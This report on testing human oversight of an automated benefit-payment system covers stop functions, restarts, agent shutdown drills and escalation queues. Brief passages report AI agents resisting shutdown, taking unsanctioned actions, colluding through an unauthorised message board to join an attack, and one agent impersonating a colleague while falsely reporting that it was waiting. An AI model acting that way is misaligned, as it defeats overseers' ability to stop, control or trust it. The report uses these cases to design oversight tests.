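Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, observed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used the tool and 30.0% after it was removed. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, so this result does not refute the Polish one.

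The measurements also differed in timing. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. A sudden outage at the benefit office resembles the Polish situation, and the third month of a suspension is closer to the Norwegian one. A planned day without the system should therefore be a reasonable guide to the start of an outage, but it may underestimate how well staff would perform in a long one.

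There is too little evidence to say whether a caseworker's skill decays, or how fast. Some regulators require recent practice anyway. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes US rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In the benefit office, one planned day a quarter without the system would give each caseworker about 15 cases to decide unaided.

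Gan and Gan also show why an office can't rely on retraining people after the system fails. Suppose skill shrinks by 10% a month without practice, and training takes four months to have any effect. By the third month people have 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of their original skill. To stay above the required level until the training helps, they must start with 1/0.729, or about 1.37, times that level. The rates are invented, but an office could estimate its own from repeated drills.

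### When the system is better than the staff

If the system makes fewer mistakes than people do, a day without it could harm people whose cases are decided that day. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, doctors who switched the AI off for 100 patients would find adenomas in about eight fewer of them.

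The benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. A three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI had already worsened the unaided doctors' performance in some of the randomised trials. Still, an office shouldn't assume its drills are harmless.

The benefit office can avoid most of the harm because it can check a decision before it pays. The caseworkers decide the day's cases unaided and record the amounts. That evening the office runs the system on the same cases, and the next morning a supervisor examines every difference. A mistake that both a caseworker and the system make will get through, but it would probably have got through on a normal day too. To test skill alone, the office can use closed cases with known correct amounts, which puts no applicant at risk. It then needs live days only for testing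 the route, the staffing and the backlog.

The drills still take time, and a better system can make the fallback more expensive to maintain. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a model of an organisation that uses an automated checker and chooses how much human practice to pay for. With the best checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation but does no routine practice, and it detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, it detects 86.8% and 75.0% respectively. Keeping enough skill to detect at least half of the errors during any disruption adds about 15% to the organisation's costs with the best checker, and nothing with the weaker ones.

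These figures come from a model, so they don't determine what the benefit office should spend. If outages are rare and short, the office may reasonably let some cases wait instead of paying for more practice. But if its decisions without the system are too inaccurate for one supervised day, it can't rely on them for a two-week stand-in period either. It would need a different fallback, such as provisional payments until the system returns.

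## Stopping the system safely

A stop has to work while the system is busy, unlike a suspension, which an office can begin when nothing is running. When a supervisor presses the stop button, the system may have read half a file, queued ten payments and written letters about money that the bank hasn't received yet. Whether the stop helps depends largely on what happens to this unfinished work.

The requirement "the button halts the system" is too vague to test. The office has to specify what the stop covers, how fast it must happen and what safe state the system must reach.

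### Scope, speed and safe state

In the benefit office, a stop could cover one application, one component such as the letter program, or the whole service. A narrow stop lets work that is going well continue. But if the fault is in a rent table that every application uses, halting one application protects only one family out of 1,000.

An organisation without a narrow stop may have to use a wide one. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, gives an example from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Tests of a narrow stop should check that the chosen part halts and that everything else keeps running.

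How quickly a system must stop depends on how quickly harm builds up. A ten-minute delay in stopping does little harm if the system only writes proposals for caseworkers to read the next day, but a system that sends payments may finish its run in that time.

Stopping too fast can also do damage. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. In the office, an abrupt cut might break the connection halfway through a payment order, leaving nobody sure whether the bank accepted it.

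An insulin pump shows why "off" may not be a safe state. The human oversight guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a smart pump system that proposes the wrong dose because a faulty device misread the patient's blood. Switching the pump off can be dangerous because pumps generally deliver only fast-acting insulin, in small amounts throughout the day, and a person with type 1 diabetes makes almost none of their own. Within hours of losing the supply, they can develop a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. If their blood sugar is already too low, however, pausing the pump is the right response because more insulin would be dangerous.

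A better safe state might be one where the AI stops setting doses, the pump delivers a fixed rate that a doctor chose in advance, and an alarm prompts the patient to check their blood sugar and pause the pump if it is low. AESIA's guide, which isn't legally binding, calls for an immediate deactivation mechanism and also refers to a business continuity plan for restoring the process. For the pump, the fallback has to begin as soon as the AI stops.

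A safe state also has to last. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled down the slope. It derailed in the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

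In the benefit office, a scheduled job might restart the halted system at 2 a.m., so the tester should check the system again the next morning, after the nightly jobs have run and somebody has restarted the server.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. The red button on an escalator is a *simple* stop. Anyone can see the danger and may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. A chemical plant needs a *sequenced* stop, in which trained operators must shut it down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls.

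Railways need a *networked* stop, since halting one train changes what is safe for the trains behind it. With AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the stop is *distributed* because different companies control different parts of the system. Halting one part may leave the activity running in another, and the system may work around the halt.

Real systems can combine these features. An escalator button would be a poor model for stopping the office's payment run, which needs a sequence and is also part of a network. The software should finish or cancel the current order before it closes the connection, and the bank and the housing department act on what it sends.

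A stop control also needs to give a visible response. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park, a London Underground station, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but they saw no reaction and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A supervisor who presses stop and sees nothing change may likewise do something worse, such as pulling out a network cable. The tester should record what the supervisor sees after pressing the button and whether it is accurate.

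### Testing the stop during a payment run

Suppose on payment day the system sends 200 approved payments to the bank in batches of ten, one batch every 30 seconds, so the run takes ten minutes. During the run, it also marks cases as paid and produces the letters. The tester reproduces this workload on a copy of the office's software, connected to a simulated bank, because a stop that works on an idle system may fail on a busy one.

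The run starts at 10:00:00, and by 10:01:30 the bank has received 30 payments. At 10:01:40 the supervisor presses stop after noticing that the amounts don't account for children. The office set the limits in the table before the test.

| Measurement | Method | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the command to the last action that any connected system receives | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
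| Actions completed after the command | Comparison of the bank's list with the time of the command | No new payments | 10 payments |
| Permissions still active | A trial order using the system's own credentials | None | The bank accepts the order |
| Work left half done | Comparison of case records, letters and the bank's list | A correct status for every case | 5 cases wrongly marked "paid"; 20 premature letters |
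| Restart | A count of payments per family after the run resumes | Exactly one each | 10 families paid twice |

The stop met its time limit, but a fourth packet reached the bank during those 20 seconds. The supervisor's screen had shown "stopped" since 10:01:45, 15 seconds before the packet arrived, so a tester who timed the stop by the screen would have missed the packet's ten payments.

The active permission is a separate fault. A *credential* is a password or digital key that lets software use an account or service. If the bank still accepts the system's credential, a process that is still running could keep paying people after the main program has halted. The office can withdraw the credential as part of the stop if it knows how. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did so "for real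 rather than on paper".

The half-finished work would cause problems the next day. The bank has 40 payments, but the case records show 45 and the letter program has produced 60 letters. The records therefore list five families as paid although the office has sent no payment orders for them, and 20 letters announce payments that the bank doesn't have. The office has to correct those records and hold back those letters before it can consider the system safely stopped.

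The tester should repeat the test with the stop at other moments, including the middle of a packet and just before the run ends. A stop that works cleanly between packets may leave an order's status unknown if it comes two seconds later.

The stop function can't recall payments that have already reached the bank. If the bank won't process them until the afternoon, the office may still be able to cancel them, but cancelling isn't always better for the families. Suppose 12 of the 40 families have children, and a fault has reduced each of their payments from 538 euros to 412. Most would rather have 412 euros today and the other 126 next week than nothing until next week. If the fault had doubled the payments, cancelling would probably be better, because the office might never recover the money.

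The 160 unsent payments also matter because those families may have rent to pay. If 48 of the families have children, the fault does not affect the other 112 payments, and staff can check and release them by hand. Leaving all 160 in the halted queue keeps the wrong amounts from going out, but it also delays 112 correct payments.

Delaying the irreversible effect of an instruction can make such decisions easier. Perez proposes that the law could require a delay for some actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles. With a two-hour hold, the benefit office could still have stopped all 40 payments. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, which seems right, since every family would wait two hours longer for its money.

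### Conditions for restart

In the test, the system resumes from payment 31, because it stored its position when the supervisor pressed stop. It therefore pays the ten families in the fourth packet a second time, an overpayment of 4,500 euros at an average of 450 euros each. If the system skipped every case marked "paid", it would pay nobody twice, but the five families with wrong records would get nothing. The office has to start from the bank's list, correct the five records and resume from payment 41.

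Correct bookkeeping is only one condition for a restart. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and set no date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, having specified the corrections every aircraft needed before its next flight.

The benefit office can likewise require evidence before it restarts the system. The tester should reproduce the missing-children fault on the copy and show that the repair removes it. All 200 cases should match the bank's list. Someone authorised to restart the system should then release one packet of ten payments and check it before releasing the other 150. The withdrawn AI models also returned in stages, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had pointed out.

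The office should also test that the system can't restart without this approval. Some servers automatically restart any program that halts, because they treat the halt as a crash.

### When nobody presses the button

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him without pressing the stop button beside them, although it was marked, it worked, and anyone there could have used it. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

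The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue can't show that the campaign helped, but the campaign is cheap to copy. Trained professionals also fail to use stops. *The Law of Stop* cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it.

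Perez describes this failure and five others. A trading agent may sell a portfolio before its owner can react. When a connected oven overheats, the only person at home may be a child without an account. Halting an agent that has shut down desalination plants does not restore the water supply. A dangerous system may resist the stop or hide the evidence that would justify it. An ordinary assistant may drift off course in steps that each look reasonable.

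The payment test would show whether the stop is too slow or leaves problems behind. It would not reveal gradual drift, which the office has to catch with its weekly sample of proposals. It also can't show whether a supervisor would decide to press the button, because in the test the supervisor is told to press it.

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to see how often anyone stops a harmful system. Two language models independently coded 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded those in which AI was incidental to the harm and analysed the remaining 1,213.

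No stop occurred in 972 cases, or 80%. In 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology was missing (126 cases) or nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it (506). A technical cutoff inside the system was responsible for only 32 of the 241 stops that did occur. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest.

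The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it, and the 80% should not be read as a failure rate for stop functions. The coding is also uncertain, because the two models' codes matched on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the codes matched, and five needed correcting.

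The finding about missing authority depends partly on a coding rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. It also reverses for physical harms, where the technology was missing in 80% of the cases without an available stop. Still, the 340 unused stops are a warning to an office that has tested only whether its stop button works, because at least some of those stops would probably have passed a functional test.

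### Stopping AI agents

Suppose the office now uses one AI agent to request missing documents, one to prepare payments and one to write letters. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as an AI model and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the agent can still use its tools.

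*The Law of Stop* lists six places to halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If the office stops only the model, the program may keep carrying out instructions it has already received. If the office cuts one tool connection, the program may try another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs, and it won't reverse payments the bank has already made. The office probably controls the tool connections, but other companies are likely to control the model and its servers, so the office needs to agree with them in advance on what they will do and whom to call.

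The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* notes that the advice also addresses public sector organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by restricting their network access and their communication with the model's infrastructure. It also recommends naming the people responsible for agent operations and warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model.

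Testers can't check whether a system stops "immediately" until someone sets a time limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test of agents on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The benefit office's system could complete six payment runs in an hour. AISI's hour also excludes the time before anyone noticed the transfers, so a tester should also measure the time from the first wrong action to the stop command.

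Expiring credentials can help when nobody notices a problem. One security expert in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommends them so that agents don't run forever. If the payment agent's credential lasted 15 minutes, it would cover the normal run but not an unexpected second one an hour later.

Homeland Security News Wire proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to systems and ceased all activity. The drill must take place while the agents are working together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group does, as an incident in July 2026 showed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform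 for sharing AI models. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often office agents would do this.

In the benefit office, the tester could start all three agents on the copy and stop only the payment agent. If the letter agent can reach the same queue, it may pick up the unfinished payments. The tester then stops all three, tries each agent's credentials, and watches the bank connection, the mailbox and any shared folders for an hour. For this, the office needs a complete list of agents and shared components. The Australian Government's *Decommission* standard similarly requires agencies retiring an agentic system to shut down individual agents securely and deal with shared computing resources.

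Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, so the stop should rely on controls that the agents cannot change. An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A drill should therefore include a stop command from an account with no authority to give one.

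### Legal duties to stop

The law gives an office little guidance on what counts as a good stop. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to stopping a system in operation. The others involve, for example, suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use the system. None of the 40 specifies the order in which to shut things down, or who may authorise a return to service and on what evidence.

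The EU AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but does not define "safe state". Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 26(5) will also require a deployer to suspend a system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The benefit office will have to decide for itself what counts as such a reason.

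Perez's survey leaves out laws on particular activities, such as financial law, which is more precise. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires a *kill functionality* that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order, which it needs to do to cancel only the orders from a particular source. Like the payments at the bank, trades that have already gone through cannot be cancelled this way.

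Because a halt can itself do harm, Article 14 of the regulation also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm or trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions. In their yearly self-assessment, firms must test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. This is a general stress test rather than a test of the kill function, but the benefit office could similarly test its stop function during a run of 400 payments as well as 200.

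California may add a requirement for outside checks. According to Financial Express, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Independent organisations would continually verify that the mechanisms work. The order doesn't yet require any company to have a shutoff, and it probably wouldn't cover a benefit office's system. But repeated testing by someone other than the provider would also be useful for ordinary systems, since a provider has little reason to look for faults in its own shutoff.

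The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would go further. Developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end access to it, suspend particular patterns of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a defined type of incident. The bill would also require developers to preserve the model and its operating data, but sets no conditions for restarting.

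The bill had not become law by October 2026, when *The Law of Stop* listed it as referred to a House subcommittee. IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button". Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its current term ends in early January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

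## Escalating a case to someone else

A caseworker can override a proposal only if she knows the right answer and is entitled to give it. If two separated parents each claim benefit for the same child, and it isn't clear which household the child belongs to, she needs somebody else to decide. The escalation has worked once that person has decided in time and the decision has taken effect in the case, and a "sent to supervisor" entry in the log doesn't prove that either has happened.

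The caseworker can escalate a file to the supervisor if she notices the problem and has permission to pass it on. The system can also escalate it, for example when its confidence in the proposed amount is below a set limit. Either way, a particular person is then responsible for deciding the case.

A notification creates no such duty. An overnight email might tell the supervisor that 12 proposals had low confidence, while the software goes on to pay all 12. To find out which of the two the office has, a tester can leave the message unanswered until after the next payment run. If the money goes out as if nobody had asked, it was only a notification. (Alarms about the whole system can travel the same way but may end in a halt.)

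How an escalation starts can also affect how late it comes. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of whom supervised an AI system that answered customers. When an algorithm handed a chat to a worker because the AI couldn't solve the problem, service quality didn't fall. When the algorithm handed over a chat because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale than in comparable chats that people had handled throughout. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings were 0.52 points lower.

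Frustrated customers were handed over later in the chat, and workers then wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. The experiment didn't randomise the type of handover, so part of the gap may be because these customers were more difficult. Still, a tester should measure how long escalation takes after the first sign of trouble, as well as whether it happens.

### The links and their tests

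There are seven steps between the first sign of trouble and the payment, and each can fail while the others work. The table gives examples of the time limits the office would set before the test.

| Link | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Submit one case just inside the system's escalation rule and one just outside; have a caseworker escalate a third by hand | The first and third enter the queue, the second does not |
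| Routing | Escalate one case of each type | Each goes to the person on the office's current list |
| Delivery | Look at the recipient's own screen | The whole file is there within five minutes |
| Acknowledgement | Have the recipient leave the case unopened | After two hours the case moves to a named deputy |
| Authority to decide | Have the recipient decide from her own account | The decision needs nobody else's approval |
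| Decision | Escalate a case with a known answer | The recipient answers the question asked, with reasons and on time |
| Return to the case | Follow the case to the payment file | The new amount is there, the hold has ended and the caseworker knows |

Without the acknowledgement link, a failed escalation can go unnoticed. In a simulated software company, an AI agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A time limit on the acknowledgement would have exposed the routing failure early.

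*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run as an example in a study of 95 other failed runs. In 31% of those, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The study covered only failed runs, so it would include few successful rescues. It still shows that a working trigger is poor evidence that the rest of the chain works.

The test with an absent recipient should use a real absence. The supervisor switches on her out-of-office reply, and the tester checks that the software doesn't count the reply as an acknowledgement. The tester then repeats the test with the deputy away too, because a chain that ends with these two people fails if both are away at once, for example on the same training course.

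For the out-of-hours test, the tester sets the clock on the copy of the software to 18:30 on a Thursday and escalates a case that is due for payment at 10:00 on Friday. If the two-hour limit counts only office hours, which start at 9:00, the case moves to the deputy at 11:00, an hour after the payment run. Every step has worked as specified, but the office has already paid the disputed amount. The office could appoint somebody to take urgent cases in the evening, or hold the payment, although a hold also hurts a family whose rent is due.

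Testing a disagreement requires two overseers. In the separated parents' case, one caseworker enters 538 euros for the mother because the child lives with her, and a second enters 412 because she thinks the child lives with the father. The tester has both save their decisions from their own accounts. Badly designed software keeps whichever figure was saved last.

The EDPS checklist calls for a formal process to resolve disagreements between overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence. This process includes a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. The checklist does not specify who should break the tie. In the benefit office, the supervisor could do it, since they would see both sets of reasons. If the supervisor is one of the two who disagree, the case has to go to someone else, and the tester should test this situation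 too. Since both caseworkers accept at least 412 euros for the mother, the office can pay that amount now and the other 126 later if the tie-breaker agrees with the first caseworker.

The answer also has to fit the question. In *DelegationBench*, a test of AI agents, Pochampally (2026) replied to agents' questions with a fixed "yes, go ahead". The agents acted in 117 of 120 cases after simple requests for permission, but in only a third of cases after questions about timing, since "yes" doesn't specify a time. Similarly, if a caseworker asks which parent should receive the money, a supervisor who clicks "approved" hasn't helped.

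### Scoring the system's escalations

To score escalations that the system starts, the office needs cases whose correct outcome it already knows. Suppose it runs the system on 1,000 closed applications, and the system proposes a wrong amount for 50 of them. The system escalates 40 applications, including 30 of those 50, so it has missed 20 escalations and made 10 needless ones.

*Recall* is the share of the needed escalations that the system made, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of its escalations that were needed, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, combine the two in a score for agents' questions:

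Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the example this gives 0.67. An agent that asks about everything gets a low score. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps in its instructions, it has 80% recall but 8% precision and scores about 0.15. A benefit office should also report the two error counts, because a missed escalation can cost a family 126 euros a month, while a needless one takes half an hour of the supervisor's time.

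Precision alone can make an escalation rule look much better than it is. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigated 60 possible frauds and got 21 wrong. The escalation rule sent two cases to a person, and both were errors, so precision was 100%. The rule missed the other 19 errors, so recall was below 10%. It had been fitted to the same 60 cases, so it might do even worse on new ones.

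Labelling the cases that need escalation also takes care. A wrong amount is a convenient sign, but some cases need escalation even when the amount is right, for example because the law reserves them for a supervisor. An evaluator can even mistake a good escalation for a failure. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), a telephone support agent correctly found a locked SIM card and passed the customer to a person. An automated judge counted this as a success in one evaluation and as a failure in another.

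A small test set may contain too few errors to show whether an escalation rule works. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, points out that a safeguard that only replaces wrong answers can't improve more cases than the system got wrong. In one of Sethi's comparisons, a statistically significant result needed six changed outcomes, but the system had made only four errors. A random sample of 100 benefit cases would contain about five wrong proposals, too few to distinguish a good escalation rule from a mediocre one.

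The office also has to choose the confidence limit below which the system escalates. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this limit from the cost of a review and the cost of a wrong decision. If a review costs 20 euros and a wrong decision costs 100, the system should escalate whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − 20/100, or 80%. This rule holds only if the system estimates that probability accurately, and most of the eight language models tested in the paper were overconfident.

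Without instructions about costs, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so at about 91%. An office therefore can't use a system's maker or size to infer how readily it will escalate.

### Whether AI agents ask before acting

An agent that fails to escalate a case may already have sent a letter or deleted a file. In most of the tests from 2025 and 2026, agents asked too rarely or at the wrong moments. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the figures are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how a current product will behave.

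Pochampally gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. Depending on the model, the agents chose to act in 20 to 59% of the cases where most human annotators would not have. They held back in 19 to 29% of the cases where most annotators would have acted.

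The models were even less careful when they had to do the task themselves. On the 48 scenarios used for this comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements about a proposed action, but it stopped to ask the user anything in only 4.2% of runs when it had tools and could act. All ten models asked less often when they could act. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but a provider's questionnaire about what its agent would do clearly can't replace observing the agent as it works.

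The annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed, and some of the models' supposed mistakes are debatable. When written rules settled the answer, the three models that Pochampally tested scored between 97% and 100%. This is encouraging for the benefit office, which can write "ask the supervisor if two people claim the same child" instead of leaving the agent to judge what is risky.

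*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also pairs 263 tasks that an agent should carry out with a version of each that it should not. An agent scored only if it handled both versions correctly, so one that always asked would get nothing. The best of 17 models succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs. Some agents acted first and raised the problem afterwards, for example by cancelling a flight before finding they couldn't book another. A tester therefore has to check the order of events as well as the agent's final message.

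The agents in HiL-Bench had to discover gaps in their instructions while they worked, and could ask a simulated colleague about them. On database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that four models solved 86 to 91% when they had all the information, but only 5 to 39% when they had to ask for some of it. The models could do the work but lacked the judgement to ask for what they needed. Training a smaller model with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved its questions and its results, so developers can reduce this fault.

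Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, although they also more often let it work without approving each step. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

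A choice between approaches accounted for 35% of the reasons for stopping, and approval before an action for 11%. Claude classified the reasons itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study therefore shows how often an agent and its users step in, but not how many escalations were missed or needless, which an office needs to count.

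### Equal accuracy, different review loads

Two systems can make equally many mistakes and still need different amounts of human help. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence figure, and answers below a chosen confidence went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

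R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers that nobody reviews, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the reviewers' accuracy. The researchers chose each confidence limit on half the cases, with a safety margin, and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system needed a lower confidence bound on R of at least 76%.

On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. GPT-5.4 passed with 39.2% of its answers going to review, and Sonnet 5 with 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence figures identified its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. By the formula, Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were about 84% accurate, against 78% for GPT-5.4. At 1,000 cases a week, Sonnet 5 would need 96 fewer reviews each week.

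However, no reviewers took part, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They also warn against comparing systems at a single target. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with the better confidence signal needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other, because its nearest usable limit overshot the target by 11 points. An office choosing between systems should compare their review loads at several targets and measure how often its own supervisor is right.

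### The supervisor's queue

The review load matters because someone has to work through it. A supervisor who spends 25 hours a week on escalated cases and settles two an hour on average can handle 50 a week. If the system and the caseworkers together escalate 40 a week, or 1.6 for each of those hours, she seems to have plenty of time.

With random arrivals, the mean time from escalation to resolution is

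W = 1/(2 − λ) hours,

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour. At 1.6 arrivals, W is 1/0.4, or 2.5 hours. At 1.9 it is 1/0.1, or 10 hours. Seven or eight more cases a week have made the wait four times as long. Since the supervisor has five hours a day for this work, the average case now takes two days instead of half a day.

This happens because she can't save up idle time. If nothing arrives on Monday morning, those hours are lost, and when six cases arrive in the afternoon they have to wait. At 1.9 arrivals an hour she is busy 95% of the time, with little slack to catch up. By Little's law, the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate times the average time each stays open, so it rises from 4 (1.6 × 2.5) to 19 (1.9 × 10).

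The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate of less than two an hour, and that each case stays in the queue until it is settled. It also assumes a single supervisor who works at a constant speed, and handling times that follow an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few very long ones). At two or more arrivals an hour, the backlog has no stable average and tends to grow without limit.

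Real offices won't match this formula exactly. If every case took exactly 30 minutes, the mean at 1.9 arrivals an hour would be 5.25 hours instead of 10. The formula doesn't apply if the system escalates its cases in one overnight batch. It also gives a long-run average, which a nearly full queue may take months to approach. A one-week test that starts with an empty queue will therefore underestimate that average. The tester can get a better estimate by replaying a busy month's arrival times with the office's measured handling times.

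Adding a second supervisor cuts the time by much more than half. Under the formula for several operators in *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, two supervisors sharing the queue would reduce the 10 hours to about 39 minutes, including the half hour of work. *SARC* concludes that an organisation can't set its escalation rule separately from its staffing. In the example, a small change to the confidence limit could add the eight cases a week that turn half a day into two.

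### Whether more escalation is safer

For a single case, escalating when in doubt is often right, because a slow answer from a person is better than a fast mistake. A wrong benefit amount may last for years, while the supervisor needs half an hour to answer.

Whether it holds for all cases depends partly on the supervisor's accuracy. In the scoring example, the system misses 20 of its 50 wrong amounts. If the supervisor gets 90% of the 40 escalated cases right, she adds four errors, and the office makes 24 mistakes instead of 50. If the system escalated all 1,000 cases and she still got 90% right, the office would make 100 mistakes. Full escalation gives fewer mistakes than the original rule only if she is right about 98% of the time or more. A good supervisor applying clear rules may well achieve that, so accuracy alone isn't enough to dismiss the objection.

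But 1,000 cases would take her 500 hours, or 20 weeks of her time for each week's applications. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, describe how each escalation delays the ones behind it, so the cost of a review rises as the queue grows. If the added delay raises the cost in the earlier example from 20 to 40 euros, the best confidence limit falls from 80% to 60%. In their mathematical model, a system should also escalate more when it becomes less reliable, which may overwhelm the reviewers.

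Letting the limit fall as the queue grows would be awkward for a public office, since two families with identical files would be treated differently depending on how busy the day was. It would be fairer to keep the rule, put urgent cases first and call in a second supervisor when the queue passes a set length. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends a cap on each reviewer's load, beyond which the organisation slows the system down, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers. It also recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules.

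Limiting the supervisor's hours protects the quality of her decisions, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that it doesn't limit the backlog. Hurrying her doesn't reliably limit it either. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, errors missed in review return as new work and add to the congestion. If the supervisor settles three cases an hour instead of two, but half of new cases return once on appeal, she still finishes only two new cases an hour, and some families have to ask twice.

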